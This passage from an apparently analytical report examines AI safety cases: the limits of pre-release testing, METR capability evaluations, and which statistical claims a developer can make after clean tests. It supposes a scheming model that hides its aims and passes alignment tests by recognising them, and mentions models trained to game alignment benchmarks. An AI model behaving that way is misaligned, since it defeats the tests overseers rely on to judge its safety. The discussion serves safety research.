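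The doubt about detection is the most serious of these criticisms, because a verdict is little evidence of safety if a dangerous model would also have received it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes more broadly that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that training may simply teach models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

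The argument from limited abilities is stronger for now, but it also rests partly on judgement and will stop working as models improve. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the trend from earlier models. By November, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

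Estimates of scheming, in which a model hides its aims until it can act on them, are especially sensitive to the prior. Suppose a scheming model passes an alignment test 95 percent of the time, because it usually recognizes the test, and an honest model passes 99 percent of the time. After a pass, someone who started with a 1 percent probability of scheming still has about 1 percent, and someone who started with 50 percent has 49 percent. As with Kaur's red-team campaigns, only a test that a scheming model is much less likely to pass than an honest one would bring their estimates closer together.

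### Criticism from safety engineering

Engineers in older industries would not rest a safety case mainly on tests before release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticizes AI safety cases for concentrating on evidence that a finished model does nothing dangerous. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because test aircraft don't crash. A safety case in this tradition starts with a list of hazards and follows the system from design until it goes out of service. The paper also criticizes the argument in the cyberattack case that Barrett and colleagues used, because it cites evidence that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack without explaining why the evidence supports that claim.

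Without this work, the document can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", an exercise that confirms a decision somebody has already made. According to the paper, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has raised a similar concern. He thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The paper replies that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

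This criticism is right about confidence limits. Tests alone can't establish aviation's failure rates, so engineers also rely on knowing how the aircraft works. AI developers can't run enough tests either, and they understand their systems much less well, so this approach is hard for them to copy. They can still record which hazards they considered and what they did about them, such as changing the training to limit a model's knowledge of biological weapons. The confidence limit from a test with no failures would then be one piece of evidence that these measures worked.

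### Claims a developer can write after a clean test

The table lists claims the developer could make after 299 clean answers, from weakest to strongest. Each claim also requires the premises listed above it, except that an assessor with a prior doesn't need the default view's condition about known facts.

| Claim | Extra premise | Views that accept it |
|---|---|---|
| The grader flagged none of the 299 answers | The record is complete and includes any earlier attempts | All |
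| None of the 299 answers was harmful | The grader notices harm when it occurs | All |
| A model with a harm rate of 1 percent or more would pass this test at most 5 percent of the time | The prompts are independent draws from one source, and the developer fixed the test plan beforehand | All |
| We will act as if M's harm rate is below 1 percent, under a rule that wrongly clears a bad model at most 5 percent of the time | The regulator accepts this error rate, and the rule covers every attempt | Neyman's view, and the conditional view for M's overall rate |
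| We are 95 percent confident that this particular limit is right | No known fact, including how M was selected, puts the limit in a group with different coverage | Default view |
| M's harm rate is below 1 percent with a stated posterior probability | A defensible prior that takes account of how M was selected | Bayesian view |
| M's harm rate in real use is below 1 percent, with the same confidence or probability | The prompts match real use, and M behaves the same way there | Each view, in its own terms |
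| Deploying M is acceptably safe | Limits on the number of uses and the damage from each harmful answer, working safeguards, and an agreed level of acceptable risk | Each view, if the safety case supports these premises separately |
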